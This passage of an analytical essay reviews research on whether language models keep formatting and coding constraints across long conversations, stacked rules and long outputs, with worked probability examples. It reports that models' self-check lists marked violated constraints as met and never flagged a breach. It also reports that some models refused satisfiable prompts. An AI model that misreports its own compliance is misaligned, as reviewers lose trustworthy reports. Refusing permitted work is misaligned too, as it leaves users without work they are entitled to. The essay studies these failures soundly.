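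The drop in adherence had little to do with length, since the largest conversation filled only 6.3% of the context window. When the user wrote only "Continue" at each turn, adherence stayed about 0.3 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 4, than when the user pressed for novelty and extra components. The models seem to have followed the newer request over the older constraint, though Kruthof leaves the mechanism open. For the shop program, this suggests that a message such as "make the checkout faster" could make the model more likely to break the rule about validating input than another ten modules of code would.

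Kruthof also tried the test on ten coding briefs, with less clear results. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed to meet all the constraints in 19 of the 20 programs it wrote in a single reply, which left little room for pressure to make its results worse. The other two models had too few runs to settle the question.

Asking a model to check its own work can't safely replace checking the output. The prompts told the models to end with a checklist of the constraints. The judge found 282 cases in which one of the five commercial models had broken or stretched a constraint. The model's checklist included the constraint in 229 of these cases, marked it as met in 223, and never flagged a breach.

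### Twelve turns and fifty turns

A larger experiment supports the flat line from turn 3 to turn 12. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, conversations of four to ten user turns with formatting constraints scattered among them, and used a program to score only the last reply. The models followed constraints from the opening message as often as those the user had only just stated. Many replies still failed, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the number of constraints rather than their age.

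Compliance seems to be worse in longer conversations. In *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), the user states one constraint at the start of a 50-turn conversation and never mentions it again. Average compliance across 11 models fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. Ten of the 11 were open models, some small. Compliance for the best performer, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, fell by no more than 12% in this setting.

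StateTrack-Bench includes a small extension to 50 turns, with 40 scenarios and three models. Between turn 12 and turn 50, compliance fell from 96.0% to 82.5% for GPT-5.4, from 100% to 95.0% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, and from 54.0% to 32.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 91.3% of the failures at turns 30 to 50, the models could still state the constraint. So compliance does decline over long conversations, though twelve turns were too few to show it, and the decline is not mainly because the models forget the constraint.

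Another part of the benchmark tested the six models other than Gemini on numerical, format and conditional rules at turns 12, 30 and 50. At turn 50 the models could state every numerical rule but obeyed only 79.2% of them, failing five of 24 tests. In all five, the model had to count something in its own reply, such as its words. A model that promises an exact word count and gets it wrong has tried to follow the rule and miscounted. "Recalled but violated" therefore covers at least two faults, ignoring a rule and trying but failing to follow it, and a fork can't separate them.

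Neither forked test includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, and GPT-5.4 is several releases old. Newer models may show the same general pattern, but probably at different rates.

### A second job in the same prompt

A second task in the same prompt can pull a model away from a constraint, as dialogue can. Mittal (2026) showed this in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, using 90 prompts from IFEval, a public collection of writing tasks whose formatting rules a program can check, such as writing an article entirely in capital letters. Mittal added one of four tasks to each prompt: a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one or more school mathematics problems, or a news article to summarise. The models were o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, all more than a year old.

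With only the writing task, the models obeyed the rule 86% to 89% of the time. Mittal reports that adding a second task lowered compliance by 2% to 21%. In the full results, the drop ranges from 1.1 percentage points for Llama with a trivia question to 19.5 for o4-mini with five mathematics problems. The experiment did not test whether the models could recall the rule, so it shows that compliance fell but not whether they forgot the rule.

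Compliance fell most on rules that applied at the end of the reply. With one mathematics problem added, DeepSeek's compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points, and that of the two other models by 17. Llama's compliance with the rule that the whole reply must be in JSON also fell by 50 points. The models did better with prohibitions. None got worse at avoiding forbidden words, and only DeepSeek got worse at avoiding commas, by 11 points. Each rule had only six prompts, so a drop of 50 points amounts to about three prompts.

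Mittal's explanation uses the psychological concept of prospective memory, which means remembering to do something later. A model must follow a ban on commas at every token, but it must produce a closing phrase only once, perhaps hundreds of tokens after reading the instruction. The shop program's rule that every module ends with a test is like the closing phrase, except that it comes due forty times.

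But some of these failures look like disagreements about what the rule covered. One prompt given to o4-mini called for a rap song about Alexander the Great that finishes with "Peace!" and nothing after it, and then a summary of a news article. The model ended the song with "Peace!" and wrote the summary underneath. The checker marked this as a violation because the reply continued after "Peace!". Another prompt called for exactly three names for a dog as bullet points, followed by a sum about balloons. The model gave three names and then set out its arithmetic in another list, which brought the number of bullet points to seven.

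Mittal read all 187 replies in which a model got the second job right but broke a rule it had kept before. In 44, the required ending appeared in the middle of the reply. In 51, the model kept the required layout for the first job but changed it for the second. In 55, it stopped following the rule when it moved to the second job. Adding a task at the end of a prompt moves the end of the reply, which is most likely to affect a rule about endings. The shop specification is less ambiguous because it says that its rules apply in every module.

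### How much of the recovery was the reminder

In a new version of the prompts, Mittal put the rule under a heading that called it important and ended with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%, often higher than it had been without a second task.

The new prompts also left out the original writing task, keeping only the rule and the added question. Instead of writing the article about sports teams in capital letters and then naming a general from the Second World War, the model only had to name the general in capital letters. Replies averaged 248 tokens instead of 558 with a trivia question, and 324 instead of 629 with a news article. The model no longer had a first task after which it could drop the format. Part of the recovery therefore probably comes from the model having less to do, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

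Another of Mittal's experiments is a fairer test because it changed only the closing reminder. It ran prompts with one to five rules and up to three mathematics problems, with and without the reminder. The reminder raised the share of replies that obeyed every rule by 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. For particular combinations of rules and problems, the effect ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 30, but each combination was tested on only ten prompts. Llama already scored 91.7% without the reminder, so it had little room to improve. Even so, these gains are much smaller than the 13 to 18 points that Mittal reports for the redesigned prompt.

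Emphasizing the format may also make models worse at the task. With the rule and the reminder in the prompt, all three models scored 6 to 10 points lower on the multiple-choice questions than they did with the questions alone.

### Prohibitions and requirements

Like Mittal, other studies found that models mostly obey prohibitions within a reply. *Don't Say It!* (2026) had models play Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using certain others. When the models had not seen the forbidden words, only 25% to 34% of their descriptions avoided them. When the prompt listed the words, Google's small Gemma 3 4B complied 91.2% of the time, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with its reasoning switched on, 97.4%. In Kruthof's six-turn conversations, models broke prohibitions less often than any other type of constraint. They left 2.5% of prohibitions unmet, compared with 19.8% of limits on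 resources, although a language model sorted the constraints into types.

In Gamage (2026), *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of replies at turn 5 but 33% at turn 16. It included a required incident number every time. Most of the other prohibitions held, and Gemma 4 showed almost no decay on any rule.

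The two results may be compatible, though my explanation is an inference that none of these experiments tested. Xiang's theorem suggests that the prompt acts late in a long text mostly through what the model has already written. If so, a requirement met in fifteen replies has left fifteen examples for the model to follow. Obeying a prohibition leaves no such examples, since fifteen replies in plain paragraphs could be plain for many reasons, but a single breach leaves an example of the prohibited behavior.

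Within one reply, the positions are reversed. The closing phrase that Mittal's prompts required hadn't appeared yet, so the model had nothing to copy. The ban on commas was still close by, and the model had written few commas that might encourage more. Gamage also suggests that models copy their own earlier replies, but accepts that the experiment can't separate this from dilution.

Leaving no example can't be the only reason prohibitions decay, because then all of them would, and most did not. Perhaps they decay only when they also forbid something the model has a strong tendency to do. Chat models readily produce bullet lists when someone asks for a report, but they can easily avoid one uncommon word.

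The inference gives a testable prediction for the shop program. The rule that every module ends with a test should get easier to keep as the number of modules grows. The model should be more likely to break the ban on anything outside the standard library, especially in the first module where an outside package would be the obvious choice, say for taking card payments. But the earlier modules still give some evidence of that ban, because each one opens with a list of the libraries it uses, and twenty lists with only standard names are a pattern of sorts.

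### Twelve facts in a noisy conversation

One experiment seems to contradict the idea that long conversations do harm. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, gave a model 12 facts and rules at the start of a conversation, such as the code name of a project. Each later user message added 400 to 800 words of irrelevant text, some of which contradicted the facts. The model then had to summarise the session or answer a question that depended on the facts.

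GPT-4o still had all 12 correct at turn 142, when Ma and Liu ran out of time. A DeepSeek model had all 12 correct at turn 200, the end of the test. When the user tried to change the project's name in passing, GPT-4o responded with the original name and a request for clarification.

This is good evidence against the belief that models inevitably lose what they read first. It is much weaker evidence about compliance, because every turn tested recall. The models often repeated the facts word for word in their summaries, which stayed in the conversation, so at turn 150 the model could copy the code name from its own reply at turn 149. StateTrack-Bench forks its dialogues to keep such answers out of the history. Ma and Liu describe their test as mostly retrieval with minimal reasoning, and suggest that results could differ in a conversation with changing topics or a multi-step task. In another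 part of the same study, the models left out parts of single, fairly short answers.

The conversation may not have fitted in the context window either. Ma and Liu assumed that it did, estimating about 500 tokens per turn. But 200 messages of 400 to 800 words total 80,000 to 160,000 words, and GPT-4o's window holds 128,000 tokens. If some of the early text did drop out for either model, the facts survived only because the model kept repeating them. The experiment would then demonstrate how well restating preserves information.

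By analogy, a model at module 40 of the shop program could very likely recite all six constraints. The StateTrack-Bench figures suggest this too, and also that reciting them is weak evidence that module 27 followed them.

### What restating a constraint can fix

The case for restating a constraint is strongest when the model fails because it read the constraint long ago. In some *SEQUOR* conversations, a new constraint replaced the old one every ten turns. Each time, average compliance returned to its turn 1 level, even at turn 41, then fell again, often faster than after the first constraint. Forty turns of history evidently did not stop the models from obeying a constraint they had just read. However, a new constraint isn't quite the same as a repeated one, because the history contains no replies that break the new one.

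*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* tests whether a model that has broken a rule follows it again after a reminder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered fully in 75% of its 12 cases and GPT-5.4 in 71% of its seven. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered fully in 53% of its 47 cases and not at all in 19%. Most of these models could already state the rule, so the reminder can't have worked by restoring lost information. It presumably gave the rule more weight or put it closer to the text the model was about to write.

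Structured state anchoring is a more elaborate remedy. Software shows the model a list of the active constraints at every turn and rewrites each constraint as a condition the software can check, such as "exactly three bullet points". It then checks each reply and, if the reply fails, asks for a new one, up to twice. At turn 12, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 54.0% of the tests with no help, 65.6% with a plain reminder and 78.4% with the full method. The stronger models had less room to improve. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 88.0% to 96.0%, and GPT-5.4 from 96.0% to 99.2%.

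*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* reports that, on average, 62% of the gain came from the repeated list, 14% from the rewriting, and 24% from the checks and retries. The list used only about 13% more tokens, but the full method made Gemini's replies take more than twice as long because so many failed the check and had to be generated again.

Repeating the constraints cannot do much for a model that miscounts its own words, though a checker can help. It also does little when the model puts something else ahead of the constraint. Kruthof added a reminder of the brief after turns 2 and 4. This cut the rate of proposals that broke a correctly restated constraint from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but left it almost unchanged for Llama-3.3-70B, at 93.4% before and 92.1% after. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 25.0%. If forgetting had been the cause, the reminder should have helped all three models.

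A model can learn to state its current rules correctly and still not follow them. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to write out the current rules before each reply in conversations where the user adds, changes and withdraws formatting rules. On the kinds of rules it had trained on, Llama then listed the rules exactly right in 92% of turns, including which ones the user had withdrawn. Yet it followed withdrawn rules 26% of the time, up from 11% before the training.

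Giving the untrained Llama an external, correct list of only the rules in force raised the share of those rules it obeyed from 80% to 88%. When the list also named the withdrawn rules, under a heading telling the model not to follow them, it followed 38% of them, compared with 13% when it had no list. At least in a small model, naming a rule to avoid can make the model more likely to follow it. Further training on pairs of the model's own replies, one that followed a withdrawn rule and one that did not, cut the share of withdrawn rules it followed to 9%.

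A list of constraints also has to be kept up to date. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* reports 35 tests in which the user changed or withdrew a rule and the model was then given the old list. The model followed the outdated rule in 26 of them. It did so once when given only the conversation, and never when given a corrected list. A harness that repeats the shop specification before every module could cause the same error. If the user decides after module 20 that errors should no longer go through `report_error`, someone has to update the repeated text too, or modules 21 to 40 will probably keep calling it.

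## Separating the length of the text from the number of constraints

A forty-module program gives a model four times as many chances to break a rule as a ten-module program. Checking the shop program's six constraints takes 60 tests over ten modules and 240 over forty. A model could be no more likely to break a rule in module 40 than in module 1 and still write a faultless ten-module program far more often than a faultless forty-module one. Many benchmarks report joint compliance, the share of outputs that obey every constraint, and readers can easily mistake a fall in that share for forgetting. Longer jobs also tend to have more requirements, which lowers the share further.

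### Nine perfect programs in a hundred

Suppose the model obeys each constraint in each module 99% of the time, and that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of passing $n$ checks in a row is then $0.99^n$:

$$0.99^{6} \approx 0.94, \qquad 0.99^{240} \approx 0.09.$$

So 94% of single modules are perfect but only 9% of whole programs are, even though the model never gets worse at obeying constraints. The average program contains 2.4 faults. For half of the programs to be perfect, the model would have to obey each constraint 99.7% of the time, and for 90% to be perfect, 99.96% of the time.

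Real decay would mean that the failure rate rises with position in the text. The table compares a model that fails 1% of checks throughout with one whose failure rate rises steadily from 1% in module 1 to 3% in module 40.

| Modules written | Whole program perfect, steady rate | Whole program perfect, rising rate | Latest module perfect, steady rate | Latest module perfect, rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
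| 1 | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 10 | 55% | 48% | 94% | 92% |
| 20 | 30% | 17% | 94% | 89% |
| 40 | 9% | 0.8% | 94% | 83% |

The share of perfect programs collapses with or without decay. A steady failure rate of 1% leaves 9% of programs perfect, and so does a rate that rises from 0.5% in the first module to 1.5% in the last. The share of perfect modules stays flat when the failure rate is steady but drops from 94% to 83% when it rises, so a tester who wants to detect decay has to score each module and compare early ones with late ones.

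The independence assumption matters too, because real faults often come in clusters. A model that misreads the rule about cents may break it in all 40 modules. Suppose the model either keeps a rule throughout a program or breaks it throughout, and breaks each rule in 1% of programs. It still passes 99% of all checks, but 94% of programs are perfect. If every program instead had two or three faults, the average would still be 99%, but no program would be perfect. The 9% figure, which assumes independence, is therefore a reference point, and only data can show how close a real model comes to it.

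### Up to twelve constraints in one reply

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, held the task fixed and varied only the number of instructions. Their writing test, like Mittal's stacked rules, builds on IFEval. It adds one to ten compatible formatting instructions to each of 216 IFEval tasks. A second test adds up to six style rules to each of 500 short Python problems. Programs checked whether the models followed every instruction. The ten models dated from 2024 and early 2025.

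On the Python problems, GPT-4o obeyed 93% of the rules when given one rule and 94% when given six. The share of its programs that obeyed every rule fell from 93% to 68%. If it obeyed each of six rules independently 94% of the time, 69% of its programs would obey all six, so multiplication accounts for nearly all of the drop.

The writing tasks gave a different result. When the number of instructions rose from one to ten, the share of individual instructions that GPT-4o followed fell from 94% to 85%, and the share of replies that followed all of them fell from 94% to 21%. If the individual rate had stayed at 94%, 54% of replies would have followed all ten. At 85%, the same calculation gives 20%, close to the observed 21%. The drop from 94% to 54% therefore comes from having more instructions to follow, and the rest comes from GPT-4o following each one less reliably.

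Harada and colleagues made this comparison for six models. They estimated joint compliance with ten instructions by multiplying the success rates for the individual instructions. The estimate was off by 34 points on average when they measured those rates one instruction at a time, and by 2 points when they measured them with all ten instructions present. So failures within a single reply were close to independent, but the success rate for each instruction depended on how many instructions were present.

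A model that follows a rule less often when given more rules hasn't necessarily forgotten it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code to 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, and 2% of the time alongside the other five. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 99% to 20%. One possible cause is the rule that every file include the MIT License notice, whose long sentences the model must wrap by hand. Kutomanov (2026) argues more generally in *Instruction Capacity* that formatting rules all apply to the same text, so each new rule narrows the range of acceptable replies and makes the task itself harder. Such tests can't show how much of the decline comes from a limit in the model. The shop program has less of this problem, since validating input and storing times in UTC hardly interfere with each other.

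Using a language model as the judge can hide much of the decline. At ten instructions, GPT-4o judged 66% of replies fully compliant, while the checking programs passed 21%.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, ran a similar test on 15 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus. Each prompt asked for a short text and set 1 to 12 constraints from a pool of 36 types. The average pass rate for individual constraints started at 72% and fell by about 8% of its value with each added constraint. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, obeyed every constraint in more than half its replies until prompts had seven constraints. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three constraints or fewer. Many of these constraints, such as avoiding a letter or writing sentences whose lengths read the same forwards and backwards, are much stricter than the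 shop's.

Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent. The average correlation between pairs of constraints was 0.067, where zero would mean that failing one made failing another neither more nor less likely. The most strongly linked pairs depended on the same feature, such as the number of sentences. In the pooled results for eight constraints, however, the models obeyed each one 41% of the time. If failures were independent, fewer than one reply in a thousand would have met all eight, but 5.7% did.

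Part of the gap must come from averaging 15 unequal models, because a strong model produces many perfect replies that the average rate hides. Some replies also fail every constraint at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused about half of the prompts that they could have satisfied but failed. Claude 4.7 Opus moved from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 tokens to 16,384, so a good part of its apparent trouble with constraints came from replies being cut off.

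A model that fails a prompt once also tends to fail it on later tries. Vasileva gave three models five tries at each prompt and counted a success if any try met every constraint. This raised the success rate over a single try by about two fifths of what independent tries would have added. Generating five versions of the shop program and picking the best would therefore probably help less than it would if the versions failed independently.

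### From 10 rules to 160

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, tested many more constraints. They asked 20 models to write a business report containing a list of required words, and lengthened the list from 10 words to 500. With 500 required words, the best model included 68% of them. That figure is an average over individual words, so it isn't lowered by the multiplication that produces the 9% in the shop example. The average fell as the list grew, which means the models followed each instruction less reliably.

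According to Kutomanov, the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed almost flawless up to a critical number of words and then declined quickly, while GPT-4.1 declined in a straight line. With 150 to 200 words on the list, models missed the later ones noticeably more often than the earlier ones. These are 2025 models. Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI applications, describes a 2026 rerun with newer models in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, whose title sums up the results. Even with perfect memory, though, fitting 500 business terms into one coherent report is harder than fitting in ten.

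Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, instead measured how often an essay followed all its rules. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, and a program checked the results. Five rules were the same every time: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. Each model wrote 160 essays at each number of rules. Eliav did not compare the scores with what independent errors would produce, but the published rates make this possible. If errors are independent and accuracy per rule stays the same as rules are added, a model that gets all ten rules right 94% of the time should get all twenty right $0.94^2$ of the time, or 88%, and all forty right $0.94^4$ of the time. The table shows the actual share of perfect essays, with this no-decay prediction in brackets.

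| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% (88%) | 23.8% (77%) | 0% (60%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% (84%) | 31.2% (71%) | 1.9% (51%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% (72%) | 11.9% (52%) | 0% (27%) |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% (53%) | 10.0% (28%) | 0% (8%) |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% (35%) | 9.4% (12%) | 0.6% (1.4%) |

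Qwen 27B stays close to the prediction throughout, so a steady failure rate per rule and a growing number of rules are enough to explain its collapse. The other four models fall far below the prediction by 40 rules. Claude Sonnet 5's figures imply that it obeyed each rule about 99.4% of the time with 10 rules and 96.5% with 40. The comparison treats all rules as equally hard, but Eliav describes the five fixed rules as harder than the rest. Those five make up half of the list at 10 rules and a sixteenth at 80, so a model whose obedience to each rule did not decline should do better than the bracketed figures, and the true shortfall is probably larger than the comparison shows.

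When given 40 or more rules as prose or as a table, Gemini often returned a fragment of its own rule-checking and no essay, a failure that has nothing to do with losing track of rules.

Eliav writes that perfect essays disappear by 80 rules for every model. This is nearly right. At 80 rules, Gemini wrote three perfect essays out of 160 and Qwen 27B wrote one, and from 120 rules on there were none. However, a model that followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time would write fewer than three perfect essays in 160, so the number of perfect essays barely distinguishes it from a model that ignores half the rules.

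### What "constraint decay" measured

*Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026), presented at the Conference on Language Modeling in October, is the study people most readily cite for coding agents losing their instructions. Daniel Vaughan (2026) writes on a blog about OpenAI's Codex that the agent "silently discards the constraints you specified". Techyon's *Constraint Decay* describes agents whose adherence to their initial constraints tends to degrade. Readers could easily picture an agent that follows its instructions at first and forgets them as the session goes on.

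The experiment varied the number of structural requirements and did not compare early and late parts of a session. In 80 tasks, agents started from an empty folder and built the same web service for publishing articles, using one of eight web frameworks. The baseline prompt specified only the framework. Fuller versions added up to three requirements: a four-layer code structure, a particular database, and a particular library for talking to the database. A suite of 291 automated checks tested how the finished service behaved, and separate programs tested whether the code met the structural requirements.

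Eight pairings of model and agent software passed more than half the checks at the baseline. Under the full specification, the share of checks they passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points, with a range of 14 to 45. The models included GPT-5.2, Kimi-K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.5, all now several releases old.

The kind of requirement added to the prompt mattered more than the number of requirements. Comparing tasks that differed in a single requirement, Dente and colleagues found that PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19 points, SQLite by 14 and the layered structure by 9. The database library lowered them by only 1 or 2 points, about the size of the measurement error. GPT-5.2's score recovered from 27% to 48% when the library was added, although it should have fallen further if only the number of constraints mattered. Dente and colleagues suggest that naming the library made it clearer how the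 code was meant to access the data.

The agents mostly followed the structural requirements. A run that broke one scored zero, but removing that penalty only reduces the average loss from 30 points to 28. Dente and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 sort the failed runs of two models by cause. Breaking a constraint was the main cause in 1% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's 194 failures and in none of MiniMax's 28. About 71% of failures were logic errors, in which the server ran but behaved wrongly, often because a database query returned the wrong rows. These errors don't show that the agent forgot a constraint, since it can use PostgreSQL as instructed and still write a bad query.

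The independent baseline greatly underestimates how many runs pass every check in these results. With no extra requirements, MiniMax under the OpenHands agent passed 95.6% of the 291 checks on average, and 41.7% of its runs passed all of them. If the checks were independent, only about one run in 500,000 would have done so. Faults in a connected program cluster far more than formatting errors in an essay, because one bug in the login code can fail dozens of checks.

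Dente and colleagues added 20 tasks in which the agent had to restore a missing feature to an existing codebase and work out the conventions from the code. GPT-5.2 did best, completing 50% to 55% of them. The difficulty therefore isn't limited to starting from an empty folder, though Dente and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't establish that the structural requirements caused it.

### Tests that hold one of the two still

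Kutomanov designed a test in which text length and the number of rules can vary separately. The model receives a meaningless stream of one-syllable nouns and a list of rules such as "lake -> stone", and must copy the stream, making every replacement. No rule makes another harder to satisfy. Each appearance of a listed word is one check, with a known position in the text and in the list. A tester can repeat words to lengthen the text without adding rules, or add rules while keeping the length fixed.

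In 642,430 such checks, GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. Kutomanov reports that success fell as each kind of load increased, including the length of the text. This is direct evidence that length has its own effect, though it comes from a small 2024 model doing an artificial task.

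Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) studied a case closer to the forty modules, in which one prompt holds many items, such as film reviews to rate, and the model must process each one separately. All the models did slightly worse with roughly 20 to 100 items, on tasks they did well when given one item at a time.

The 50-turn conversations in *SEQUOR* also avoid the multiplication, because the user sets one constraint and a judge scores each turn separately. The fall in compliance from the first turn to the last therefore looks like real decay. Kutomanov cautions that the judge, a language model, rejected 11.5% of correct answers, and that the data don't show whether it does so more often late in a conversation.

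The long-output test in LongGenBench is harder to interpret. Its prompts always contain seven special instructions, so the number of constraints looks constant while the length doubles. But according to Kutomanov, an instruction that applies to many places counts as followed only if the model follows it in all of them. A garden on every tenth floor from the 20th means nine gardens in the 100-floor skyscraper. Continuing that pattern to the top of the longer, 300-floor version would mean 29. A model that includes each required garden 99% of the time would get the instruction fully right in 91% of the shorter designs and 75% of the longer ones. A lower score for special instructions on the longer task therefore need not mean that the model was less reliable on each floor.

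## Outputs that stop early or skip sections

If a prompt asks for a 300-floor design with a garden on floor 240 and the output has no garden there, the model may have forgotten the instruction, or it may have stopped writing at floor 200. A score for following special instructions counts both as the same failure. A reply that stops early fails every instruction about the missing part, however well the model followed the earlier ones.

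### How a reply ends

A language model's vocabulary includes a token that marks the end of a text, which *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, calls the end-of-sequence token. The reply ends when the software picks this token. Its probability is usually close to zero, since few texts end mid-sentence, but it rises wherever a reply could plausibly finish.

The shop program has 39 such places before its last module, one after each finished module. If the model ends its reply at each of them with probability $p$, it reaches module 40 with probability $(1-p)^{39}$. When $p$ is 2%, that probability is 45%. For the model to reach module 40 in nine runs out of ten, $p$ would have to be below 0.27%. Even a small, constant chance of stopping therefore leaves many long programs unfinished.

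A model's output limit is separate from its context window. The context window of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 could hold a 100,000-word novel seven times over, but a single reply can be only about 96,000 words long.

### The length of the training examples

Chat models learn where to end a reply largely from supervised fine-tuning, a training stage in which the model imitates example replies. In 2024 those examples were mostly short. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words. None wrote much more than 2,000 words, although no reply reached its token limit. For requests above 10,000 words, the average reply was shorter because more models refused.

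To find the cause, Bai and colleagues trained an open model, GLM-4-9B, on three versions of a set of 180,000 example chats, which excluded replies longer than 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words respectively. The longest texts the resulting models could write were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. The last version kept 99.9% of the examples, so only 0.1% of the replies in the full set were longer than 2,000 words. The model's earlier training had included much longer documents, but this evidently did not help it write longer texts.

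LongWriter added 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words to the training set. GPT-4o had written them one paragraph at a time from a plan. They made up about 3% of the new set, and models trained on it wrote more than 10,000 words in one reply. This is good evidence that the length of training examples affects output length, because the experiment changed the examples and the outputs got longer.

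However, fine-tuning on short examples does not always limit a model to short outputs. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 1,388 human-written stories, none longer than 4,000 words. Asked for stories of 8,000 to 12,000 words, the fine-tuned model wrote 91% of the requested length on average, or more than 7,000 words. The writing was very poor, though, and on requests for 1,000 to 2,000 words the model wrote four times too much. Before this training, Qwen3.5-9B already wrote 88% of the requested length on the longest requests, so it had probably learned to write at length from earlier examples.

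### Falling short of a thousand words

When Ma and Liu asked GPT-4o for a 1,000-word analysis of the economic impacts of climate change, it wrote 326 words, which a 2,000-word ceiling cannot explain. When they added an instruction to be as detailed, exhaustive and lengthy as possible, it wrote 988. The same instruction raised a DeepSeek model's output from 130 words to 712.

GPT-4o also gave only five challenges in aligning AI with human values when the prompt asked for at least eight. The extra instruction shortened that reply from 299 words to 269. GPT-4o's explanation of quantum mechanics left out two of the five topics in the prompt.

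The experiment was small, with three prompts and one published word count per condition. The runs with the extra instruction also used a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, so the comparison changed two things at once. But the prompts and replies were far too short for context rot to matter. GPT-4o could write 988 words on the subject but by default wrote only a third as many.

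Models differ widely in their default length. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), replies to prompts with a 1,000-word limit averaged 280 words for Grok 4 and 881 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both obeyed the limit, which only set a maximum. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 612 words with that limit and 393 without one, so the limit seems to have acted partly as a target.

### Floors that were never written

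LongGenBench can separate the parts a model skipped from the instructions it ignored. Of the seven special instructions in each prompt, five apply to a single place in the text, one to a range, and one at regular intervals. Wu and colleagues calculated one score using only the instructions whose place the model reached in its text and another using all of them. The table gives both scores for the 16,000-token and 32,000-token tasks.

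| Model | Parts written, 16K | Parts written, 32K | Followed, of those reached, 16K | Followed, of those reached, 32K | Followed, of all, 16K | Followed, of all, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 94.3% | 66.2% | 29.7% | 34.4% | 27.1% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 79.3% | 63.1% | 34.4% | 43.3% | 29.2% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.5% | 77.6% | 23.4% | 28.9% | 22.0% | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 81.8% | 48.2% | 25.7% | 35.4% | 20.4% | 15.7% |
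| LongWriter-8B | 46.0% | 34.5% | 32.6% | 36.3% | 14.2% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97.0% | – | 34.8% | – | 33.4% | – |
| GPT-4o | 67.2% | – | 42.9% | – | 24.4% | – |

The two OpenAI models have no scores for the longer version because each could write only about 16,000 tokens in one reply.

Every model tested on both the shorter and longer versions of the task followed a smaller share of all instructions on the longer one, but a larger share of the instructions it reached. The overall share fell because the models wrote fewer of the longer task's parts. These results don't rule out forgetting, because a model that stops early reaches only the early instructions, which may be easier. Even among the instructions they reached, the models followed fewer than half.

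Wu and colleagues saw some models write only the parts mentioned in the special instructions, and others stop after an opening stretch. Like Bai and colleagues, they suspect the fine-tuning examples are the cause. Longer examples were not enough to fix the problem, however. LongWriter-8B, which Bai's group had trained on long outputs, wrote the longest texts of any model at both lengths but completed less than half of the parts.

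### Five hundred sections

The results so far come from one attempt at each task, and another attempt may produce a very different length. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VOLTBench, a benchmark for studying this variation. Its tasks ask for 5 to 500 sections and up to about 100,000 words, in English or Chinese. They include free writing, such as novels, diaries and customer-service dialogues, and structured output, such as libraries of Python functions or lists of company profiles. The prompts tell the model to keep going until it has finished every section.

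They ran each request five times. If the runs have lengths $L_1, \dots, L_N$ with mean $\mu$, the length variation coefficient is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

$$\mathrm{LVC} = \frac{1}{\mu}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(L_i-\mu)^2}.$$

Mean length accuracy compares the mean with the requested length $L^*$:

$$\mathrm{MLA} = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{|\mu-L^*|}{L^*}\right)\times 100.$$

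In the 100-section task, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 445 words on average, with a standard deviation of 76 words, or 17% of the mean. The published accuracies imply a target of 20,000 words, so its accuracy, the average length divided by the target, was 2.2%.

| Model | Mean words | Variation | Length accuracy | Mean sections, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 1.9% | 0.9% | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 350 | 26.5% | 1.7% | 4.3 |
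| Qwen2.5-7B | 445 | 17.0% | 2.2% | 10.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 33.9% | 4.8% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,198 | 8.6% | 6.0% | 4.3 |
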